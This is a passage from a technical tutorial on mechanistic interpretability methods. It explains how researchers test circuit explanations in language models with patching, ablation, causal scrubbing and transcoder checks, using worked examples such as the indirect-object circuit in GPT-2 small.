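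Groups of features also differ in how strongly their activations must be changed to affect the output. In the acronym circuit, reversing the activation of "say _A" barely affected the output "DAG", but multiplying the activation by −5 had a larger effect. This group has only one feature, which acts on the output mainly through "say DA_".

Stronger interventions are harder to interpret. Multiplying a feature by −5 pushes the model outside its normal range, so the result shows what the feature can do to the output, which may be more than it did on the original prompt. Birardi and Paulo started by amplifying features with M set to 20, a standard value for single features, but most of their successful edits needed an M of about 2.4 or 6.9. Weaker edits could leave the old answer in place, and stronger ones sometimes disrupted the text. Reporting results over a range of strengths is better than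 reporting only the one that worked, and control features should be tested over the same range.

### Which layers to change

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and changing all of them during a normal run can count its effect twice. Suppose a layer-1 feature contributes 1 unit to the MLP output of layer 2 and 1 unit to that of layer 3, but in the original model layer 3 produces its unit only because it reads the one from layer 2. Subtracting the unit at layer 2 then also removes the unit at layer 3. If the researcher subtracts another unit at layer 3, the contribution there falls to −1 instead of 0, so the intervention removes 3 units in total when the feature supplied only 2.

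Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what each MLP output in the range should be without the feature, and hold the outputs at those values. In the example, both contributions would be exactly 0. After the range, the MLP layers respond normally, but the attention patterns stay as they were in the original run.

The drawback is that an intervention has no knock-on effects inside the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a layer-3 feature may respond to the change, but its effects on the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 are lost. Iterative patching includes these effects by recalculating the features at each layer in the range, but errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. It also relies on the transcoder to predict the response, when the test is meant to check the transcoder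 against the model.

Some predictions are almost certain to succeed under constrained patching. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. With the attention patterns fixed, A's direct effect on B depends on the same fixed weights that the graph uses. If B reads from the layer where the patching range ends, the result is guaranteed to match the graph's prediction. Changes in C and the token's probability provide a stronger test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as their most important evidence.

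The choice of range can also make a result look stronger than it is. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. If an irrelevant group of features has a 5% chance of producing an impressive effect at any given range, the chance that at least one of ten independent ranges looks impressive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Effects at neighbouring layers are related, so the real figure would be lower, but the largest of several results is still biased upwards. An experiment that reports only the largest effect can support the claim that the features can affect the output, but it is poor evidence for the size of the effect or the layer where it happens.

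Researchers can correct for this by choosing the range on separate prompts, or by letting the control features use their own best range. They can also predict the effect at every range. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through letter features in layer 13 and later. As the range is extended, the effect should therefore stop growing before layer 13 and shrink after that, because the range then covers the letter features and prevents them from responding.

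### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". The graph shows the model working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately:

- On the ones-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates "sum ends in 5".
- On the magnitude path, features for the rough size of each number activate one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates "sum near 92".

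The paths then combine to activate "sum ends in 95" and produce the answer. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

Features such as "_6 + _9" work like entries in an addition table. They are necessary because each of the two numbers contributes separately to a feature's input, and the contributions are added. The input for 1 + 4 plus the input for 2 + 3 therefore equals the input for 1 + 3 plus the input for 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect a sum of 5 in one step.

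If the two paths are separate, interfering with one should leave the other mostly intact. The researchers reversed each group of features in turn:

| Features reversed | Should weaken | Should stay about the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | "_6 + _9", "sum ends in 5", "sum ends in 95" | "sum near 92" | As predicted; the answer becomes 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | The same features | "sum near 92" | As predicted; the answer becomes 91 |
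| Rough size of either number | "sum near 92" and the features leading to it, "sum ends in 95" | The ones-digit path | As predicted |
| "_6 + _9" | The correct last digit | The approximate size | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "sum ends in 95" | The exact answer | The approximate size | Answers spread over a wider range |

Suppressing either the 6 or the 9 changed the last digit of the answer but left the tens digit at 9, which supports two separate paths. The experiments don't support the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit. Doubling would explain the answer 98 when the 6 was suppressed, because 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8. But it also predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, because 6 + 6 = 12, and the model wrote 91. A researcher who had seen only the 98 could easily have included doubling in the explanation.

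Some feature labels also had to change. The researchers had first taken the "_6 + _9" feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5, because in ordinary text a number ending in 5 tends to follow in both cases. To tell the two apart, they plotted the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for any sum ending in 5 would be active on 32 + 53, but a "_6 + _9" feature would not. From text examples alone, they also had trouble separating magnitude features of different precision. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers because those numbers were common in the examples. Few other tasks allow researchers to check every possible input, so similar mistakes in other circuits are harder to find.

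Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model can find the year by adding 36 to 59. If the feature supplies the last digit, replacing it with "_9 + _9" should change that digit to 8, since 9 + 9 is 18. When they made this replacement, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the earlier 98 because we could predict the new digit from the explanation, and because the test used text that doesn't look like a sum.

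### Replacing Texas with California

Substitution can also test whether a model uses an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues began by suppressing features. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but not "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model wrote something other than a capital.

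The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because Dallas was still in the prompt and only the state features had changed. The result shows that the model can use the state to choose the capital. It doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on the Texas features and how much on the direct link.

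Birardi and Paulo made similar swaps in Gemma-2-2B on a much larger scale:

| Task | Pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

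A second control for the state capitals used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, and succeeded in 4.2% of cases. The labels therefore provide information that influence alone does not.

For each pair, the researchers changed the features for the city, the state and the capital, separately and in every combination, and counted a success if any version worked. These percentages are therefore not success rates for the intermediate step, in which the model identifies the state. Activating "say Sacramento" can produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model normally identifies the state first. Only swaps that change the state features alone test that step.

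### How accurately graphs predict interventions

Individual examples can be unrepresentative. A more general measure is the Spearman rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effects of ablation, which Ameisen and colleagues found to be 0.72. It would be 1 if the graph put every effect in the right order.

The figure covers only the size of the effects. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute change, and getting the direction of an effect wrong would not lower a graph's score. They also used constrained patching over a short range of layers, where some direct effects are nearly certain to agree with the graph.

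They then made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the original model's activations changed by (1, 0), the replacement's might change by (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity is 0.8, and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

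The match got worse with each further layer. The direction of the predicted change drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed, so it can't rescale a large change as the original model does. The graph is therefore most reliable for effects a few layers away. Over many layers, a prediction may still get the direction of the output's change right but misjudge its size.

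### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

Each experiment described so far tests one part of an explanation. Two other methods start from a complete hypothesis, written as a simple algorithm whose variables correspond to particular activations in the network.

One method, the interchange intervention, makes the same change in a proposed algorithm and in the network, then compares their outputs. For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm might find the state from the city and then the capital from the state. The researcher runs the algorithm on Dallas but sets the state to its value for Oakland, so the algorithm returns "Sacramento". The researcher then runs the network on the Dallas prompt, replacing the activations that supposedly represent the state with those from the Oakland run. If the network also answers "Sacramento", the two agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied this approach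 to the language model Alpaca, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such tests in which the algorithm and the network agree.

This accuracy can be high for trivial reasons. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs use two cities in the same state, such as Dallas and Houston. Swapping the state then leaves the algorithm's answer as "Austin". Even if the chosen activations had no effect on the network, the network would agree with the algorithm on those 40 pairs and score 0.40. Only pairs where the algorithm's answer changes are informative.

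A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may not use the algorithm or the researcher may have looked for the variable in the wrong activations. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that testing the wrong correspondence can miss a structure that exists. *Interpretability at Scale* looks for each variable in a set of directions within the activations, so a variable doesn't need its own neurons. This gives researchers so much freedom in choosing the directions that they should test them on new pairs.

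The other method, causal scrubbing, makes every replacement that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research illustrates it with a network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D returns true if either check succeeds. Component C and the third number are irrelevant.

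In the input (5, 6, 7), the first number is greater than 3, so A's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2), and C's can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, making random replacements like these at each step, and is repeated for many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. If C had been checking the third number and D used the result, performance would fall.

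An interchange intervention usually tests whether the output changes as it should, while causal scrubbing tests whether it stays the same. A common score for causal scrubbing is the percentage of loss recovered:

(loss with shuffled outputs − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled outputs − original loss)

If the loss is 4.2 with the outputs shuffled between inputs, 0.6 after scrubbing and 0.2 originally, the hypothesis recovers (4.2 − 0.6) / (4.2 − 0.2), or 90%, of the loss. This percentage can make a hypothesis look better than it is when the model is very confident, because shuffling the outputs then produces a very large loss. In one test on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, a hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. But the scrubbed loss was 1.22, which is worse than the loss of about 0.57 from giving every input the same probability of being balanced. The loss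 itself is therefore worth reporting alongside the percentage.

Causal scrubbing is a much more demanding test than mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that its circuits, which the researchers had validated with mean ablation, were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. Meeting even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder than passing the mean-ablation test. Mean ablation gives the circuit the same background activations on every prompt, while scrubbing uses real activations from many unrelated prompts, so the circuit has to work despite the variation.

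Passing the test still doesn't show how each component does its job. If a hypothesis treats sorting a list as a single step, scrubbing can't distinguish between two sorting methods that give the same result. According to a comment on the Alignment Forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, scrubbing can tell them apart if the hypothesis divides the sorting into smaller steps and assigns them to different parts of the network. A hypothesis based on quicksort should then fail if the model uses merge sort, because the two methods produce different intermediate results.

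## How interventions mislead and how to notice

A test can mislead even when researchers write down their predictions first and use controls. An important part may seem useless because another part does the same job, or the intervention may put the model in a state it never normally reaches and make a useless part seem important. Researchers can check for signs of most of these failures.

### Parts that can replace each other

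Suppose a component outputs max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. This is an OR gate, because either input is enough. A component that outputs min(a, b) is an AND gate, because it needs both. Changing one input at a time gives these outputs:

| | Original run | Corrupt a only | Corrupted run | Restore a only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
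| AND: min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting inputs one at a time and restoring them one at a time both find inputs whose effects add together, but corrupting misses the inputs to an OR gate and restoring misses the inputs to an AND gate. A search that scores each input only by corrupting it therefore discards both of the OR gate's inputs, even though the output falls to 0 when both are corrupted.

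OR gates form easily in neural networks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. None of the three search methods tested on a gate like this found both inputs.

One sign that a circuit is incomplete is that it changes between runs. ACDC, for example, keeps only one input of an OR gate, and which one depends on the order of the search. EAP misses both inputs every time, so a circuit can be incomplete even if every run finds it. A more reliable sign is that the model still performs the task after the researcher removes the whole circuit.

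In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) score every edge both by corrupting it and by restoring it. An edge that matters only when corrupted belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters both times belongs to a sum. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, they compared the resulting circuits with circuits that had the same number of edges but were found by corrupting alone. Removing the new circuits damaged the model more than removing the old ones, and the improvement was largest for EAP. The new circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, the average difference between two circuits fell by about 22 edges for ACDC and 90 for a learned mask.

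Faithfulness barely changed, however. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits can drop the others. The labels also depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the corrupting search returns many more edges, some that belong to sums will look like parts of AND gates. Both tests also miss some gates, such as one that needs any two of its three inputs, because corrupting one input still leaves two and restoring one supplies only one.

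### Self-repair

Later parts of a language model often make up for some of an ablation's effect, which researchers call self-repair. It shows up when ablating a head lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to that logit. For example, if the direct effect is 0.5 but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

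Wang and colleagues first noticed later components compensating for a disabled one when they found backup heads in their indirect-object circuit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the examples they examined, a later attention layer then contributed more, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts of a network off, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

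Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They also found two causes that don't involve another part taking over the head's job.

First, layer normalisation can make an ablation understate a head's direct effect. Suppose the parts of the residual stream contribute 4 towards a logit, including 1 from the head, and layer normalisation divides the total by 2. The logit is 2.0 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. Ablating the head leaves 3, but it also shrinks the stream, which lowers the divisor. If the divisor falls to 1.8, the logit is 1.67, a drop of only 0.33. By a rough measure, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

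The second cause is erasure. Suppose the head adds 1 to the logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

More recent work suggests that much self-repair is of this second type. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested four models on whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the measured effect. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their values on one version of a statement to their values on the opposite version, and measured how much later units contributed to the answer.

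The later units' contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas a backup triggered by a failure should stay flat at first and then switch on. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. They already did so in the intact model, so changing the main neurons only changed how strongly these units opposed them. The researchers had selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the 52 may not be typical. Most of the evidence also comes from this one task, although seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit behaved in the same way.

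Zero ablation can also cause spoofing. If a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, setting it to 0 pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than a false statement would.

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation divisor fixed during the test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backups by ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. A backup's effect might rise from 0.1 to 1.2, while that of a head that is always important might stay at 2.0. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score measured only in the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40%, so the ranking depends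 on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

However, the researcher has to know the main heads already, and the method finds only effects that grow when those heads are removed. In the earlier example, ablating the erasing neuron raises the logit by 0.7 in the intact model but does nothing once the head is removed. Because the neuron's effect shrinks, the method would rank it low even though it caused the apparent repair.

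Another check is to remove the circuit and run the search again on what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent whether something is alive, did this in four models and found no second circuit with meaningful faithfulness. That makes a compact backup circuit unlikely, but the same search could miss a large, spread-out one.

Self-repair is usually a bigger problem for measuring importance than for finding the most important parts. Since it is rarely complete and some parts matter far more than others, the most important ones tend to stay near the top of the ranking. Parts close to the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

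### Scores that depend on the ablation

Removing everything outside a circuit can change the inputs to the parts inside it. Suppose a neuron in the circuit outputs max(s + c − 4, 0), where s is a nonnegative signal from inside the circuit and c comes from a component outside it that always outputs 4. In the full model, the neuron outputs s. Mean ablation keeps c at 4, so the circuit still works. Zero ablation sets c to 0, so the neuron outputs 0 whenever s is 4 or less. The circuit then fails even though it contains everything that carries the signal.

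A sign of this problem is that a circuit's score, or the ranking of circuits, changes with the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders described the problem systematically in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Seth, Gosalia and colleagues summarise it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), writing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Scores from papers that used different ablations are therefore not comparable.

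Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested whether faithfulness scores can be used to pick the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models, and ten small models built to contain known mechanisms. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, where the model completes a range of years, they instead checked whether the second year was later than the first. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the other prompts.

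The researchers first made circuits by replacing parts of the published circuits with parts outside them. On the Greater-Than task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs with resampled activations, 6.2% with mean ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

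They then compared circuits that four search methods had found on the language-model tasks:

| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss when misranked, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP, a learned mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

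With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, though the two circuits were usually close. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so for tasks with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 point means about three more wrong answers out of 300. Using logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence misranked about as many pairs.

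Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion, meaning that the ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit's parts operate. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and led to a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the original signals on some connections outside them, trying up to 50 subsets of connections for each pair. In 96 pairs, restoring at least one of these subsets gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring roughly 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

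This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking. It is weaker evidence that they are the main cause, because each pair had many chances to change order and the restored signals may have supplied information that the circuit lacked. Geng and colleagues also used resampled activations to measure the circuits' answers, against which they judged the scores. This favours circuits that work well under resampling, and some of the increase in errors under zero ablation may come from using different ablations for the scores and the answers. The study shows that the rankings disagree, but not that resampling gives the right one. A circuit can also match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

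Scoring circuits with at least two kinds of ablation and checking their answers on new prompts is a sensible precaution. If the circuits' ranking changes or the difference between them is small, they should be treated as tied. Restoring signals from outside a circuit can then help find the inputs it depends on. But no known method isolates a circuit without changing what its parts receive.

### Dormant pathways

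Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation, because the whole activation carries many kinds of information. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), warned that this can produce an interpretability illusion. The patch changes the output as expected, but through a dormant pathway that plays no role in the model's normal behaviour.

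For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but a value of −1 would make later layers choose a singular verb. Later layers normally get the subject's number from somewhere else in the model. A researcher runs a plural prompt and replaces the activation's component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, with its value from a singular prompt. The plural activation is (1, 0) and the singular one is (−1, 0), so the patch adds (−1, −1) and produces (0, −1). The model writes a singular verb, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it normally gets the subject's number from this direction.

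One sign of the illusion is that patching more of the activation has less effect. Replacing the whole activation changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and doesn't affect the verb. Another sign is that patching only the one direction sets the second coordinate to −1, a value it never has on a real prompt. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect are especially likely to find directions like this one.

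Ahmad and colleagues cite a published reply that disputes this claim. Part of the difficulty is that a genuine direction can look much the same as an illusory one. Suppose the model instead writes (1, 1) for plural subjects and (−1, −1) for singular ones. Later layers still ignore the first coordinate, but the diagonal direction now carries the subject's number. Patching it produces (−1, −1), which the model also produces by itself. So a direction is not necessarily an illusion just because later layers ignore part of it.

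A researcher can tell these two examples apart by also patching the whole activation and checking whether the patched values occur on real prompts. The result is less clear in a real model, because the whole activation carries other information that may interfere with the effect, and a pathway may be weakly active rather than dormant.

### Substitutes that compute the answer differently

Attribution graphs carry a further risk, because the transcoders behind them may lack mechanistic faithfulness and get the right outputs by a different process.

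*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, August 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, shows how a transcoder can compute a layer's output differently from the layer itself. The layer in the example takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, computing each one separately as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this input and produces the whole output at once, although the original layer doesn't treat the input specially.

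The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut, because handling the three 1s separately takes three active features while memorising the answer takes only one. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of the input's frequency and the penalty's strength.

The memorising feature and the original layer give the same outputs on the repeated input, so they differ visibly only when the input changes. Suppose the feature has an activation of max(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, 0) and writes (1, 1, 1) to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, its activation is 1 and its output is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the original layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature's activation also falls to 0.5, so it writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph that uses this feature would wrongly show that the first input affects all three outputs.

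Researchers can detect this by comparing Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes per unit of each input. For the three 1s, the original layer's table is

1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

while every entry in the memorising feature's table is 1. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorising feature but left some of the other features slightly distorted. Computing the full tables would be too expensive for a large model, so the training compares their effects on random vectors instead. A transcoder could still cheat by using features that are barely active but have large weights. Olah also doesn't recommend an exact match, because superposition probably adds small effects to the original Jacobian that aren't worth copying.

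The problem may also affect transcoders for real models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the Jacobians of six transcoders for Gemma 3 models matched those of the original layers. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1–0.2 lower than a sparse set of the model's own neurons. Transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the match.

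Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step that the network performs. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes intermediate results, and the second combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder that reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn the second step.

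The training penalty encourages this because it uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined decoder length of √2, or about 1.41, so writing to the second layer adds only 0.41, while a separate feature there would add 1. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

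The choice of transcoder can lead to opposite explanations of the same prediction. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph built with per-layer transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar as well as memory. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence. The graph built with cross-layer transcoders had no matching features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The experiments support the per-layer account, but the researchers acknowledge that the true mechanism is unknown and that the cross-layer graph could be right.

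A reader can first check whether the active features are concentrated in the early layers and whether a per-layer transcoder gives the same explanation. The researchers also suggest adding up the decoder lengths separately for each layer, so that writing to more layers incurs a larger penalty. They hadn't tested this, and a commenter who tried it on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

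The strongest test is to block the suspected intermediate result in the original model. If a later layer depends on that result, the behaviour should fail. Blocking it was easy in the toy network, where each intermediate result has its own coordinate. In a language model, the researcher must first find the direction that carries the result, and may find a dormant pathway instead.

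## Revising the boundary: what to add, drop, split and merge

When a proposed circuit fails a test, the kind of failure suggests what to change:

| Test result | Likely revision | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The model still performs the task without the circuit | Add the parts that take over | Which parts gain influence once the circuit is gone |
| Removing a part changes almost nothing | Drop it | Whether it matters once similar parts are gone too |
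| A part acts differently at different positions or in different contexts | Split it into several nodes | Whether opposite effects cancel in the average |
| Several features have the same inputs and effects | Merge them into one node | Whether changing each one alone has the same kind of effect |
| The circuit does much worse or much better than the model on new prompts | Extend the circuit or narrow the claim | Whether the ablation caused the difference |

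The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small illustrates most of these revisions, some made by Wang's team and others by later researchers.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object's name a higher logit than the subject's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

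The researchers started from the output and used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the two names' logits. Three heads strongly favoured the right name and mostly attended to it, so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

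The next question was how the name movers find the right name. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) make the name movers attend less to the subject. The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", where other heads have detected the repetition. Three duplicate-token heads detect it by attending to the first "John", and four induction heads detect it by attending to the word after the first "John", which two previous-token heads have marked as following "John". Together, the heads seem to find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

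The S-inhibition heads carry both the subject's name and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences that reversed one and kept the other. Reversing the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name lowered it only to 1.77. The model therefore relies more on the subject's position than on its name.

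### Adding the backups

The circuit now had 18 heads, and only the three name movers seemed to write the answer. Removing all three reduced the logit difference by just 5%, far less than expected if no other heads wrote the answer.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated. Several heads that had barely mattered before now had the largest effects, and one negative name mover had started to help. They added the eight heads that had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and didn't already belong to another group. They named these backup name movers, which describes when the heads become important better than it describes what they do. Only four of them closely resemble the original name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the last two attend mainly to the subject.

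With the eight backups, the circuit has 26 heads. Its logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it, and this percentage is often quoted as the circuit's faithfulness. It is calculated without subtracting the score of a fully ablated model. It also depends on the MLP layers, all of which the researchers left intact. Ablating every MLP layer after the first changes the model's logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't perform the task without those layers.

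Faithfulness scores gave no reason to add the backup heads. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backups or negative name movers and fewer of the heads that detect repetition. The simpler circuit was more faithful than the larger one, with a score only 0.1 away from the full model's. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an equally faithful circuit for this task that contains none of the usual heads.

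The case for the larger circuit comes from the completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares their scores. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, the larger circuit's score stayed close to the model's, while the simpler circuit often scored much lower.

They then searched for the sets of heads whose removal would most widen the gap between the circuit and the model. At each step, the search sampled ten heads still in the circuit and removed the one that widened the gap most. The gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps. The search therefore found failures beyond the known one that the backups had fixed.

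Wang and colleagues list four of the sets that the search found. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. They found such mixtures hard to interpret and left them for future work. All four sets include at least one induction head and one previous-token head, so the heads that detect repetition are a reasonable place to look for missing parts. This evidence is weak, because the sets may come from overlapping searches.

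### Dropping parts

For the minimality test, Wang and colleagues removed a chosen set of other heads before testing each head, so that substitutes couldn't hide its effect. For example, the circuit scored 0.97 with all four induction heads removed and 2.12 with one of them restored, so the restored head belongs in the circuit.

The two weakest backups are harder to justify keeping. Even with the name movers and negative heads removed, taking out either backup lowered the score only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues kept both, but someone who wanted a simpler diagram could reasonably drop them.

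Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, offer a less subjective way to decide whether to drop an edge. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the edges that path introduced and record how much the score changes. Repeating this many times shows how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. If 90 of 100 random edges change the score by less than 0.05, an edge in the circuit that changes it by 0.04 looks no more useful than a random one.

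The indirect-object circuit failed this test, so at least one of its edges appears unnecessary. It also failed two other strict tests, which check whether the circuit performs as well as the model and whether removing it leaves the rest of the model with no information about the task. In two of the six published circuits that Shi and colleagues examined, removing 20% of the edges had little effect.

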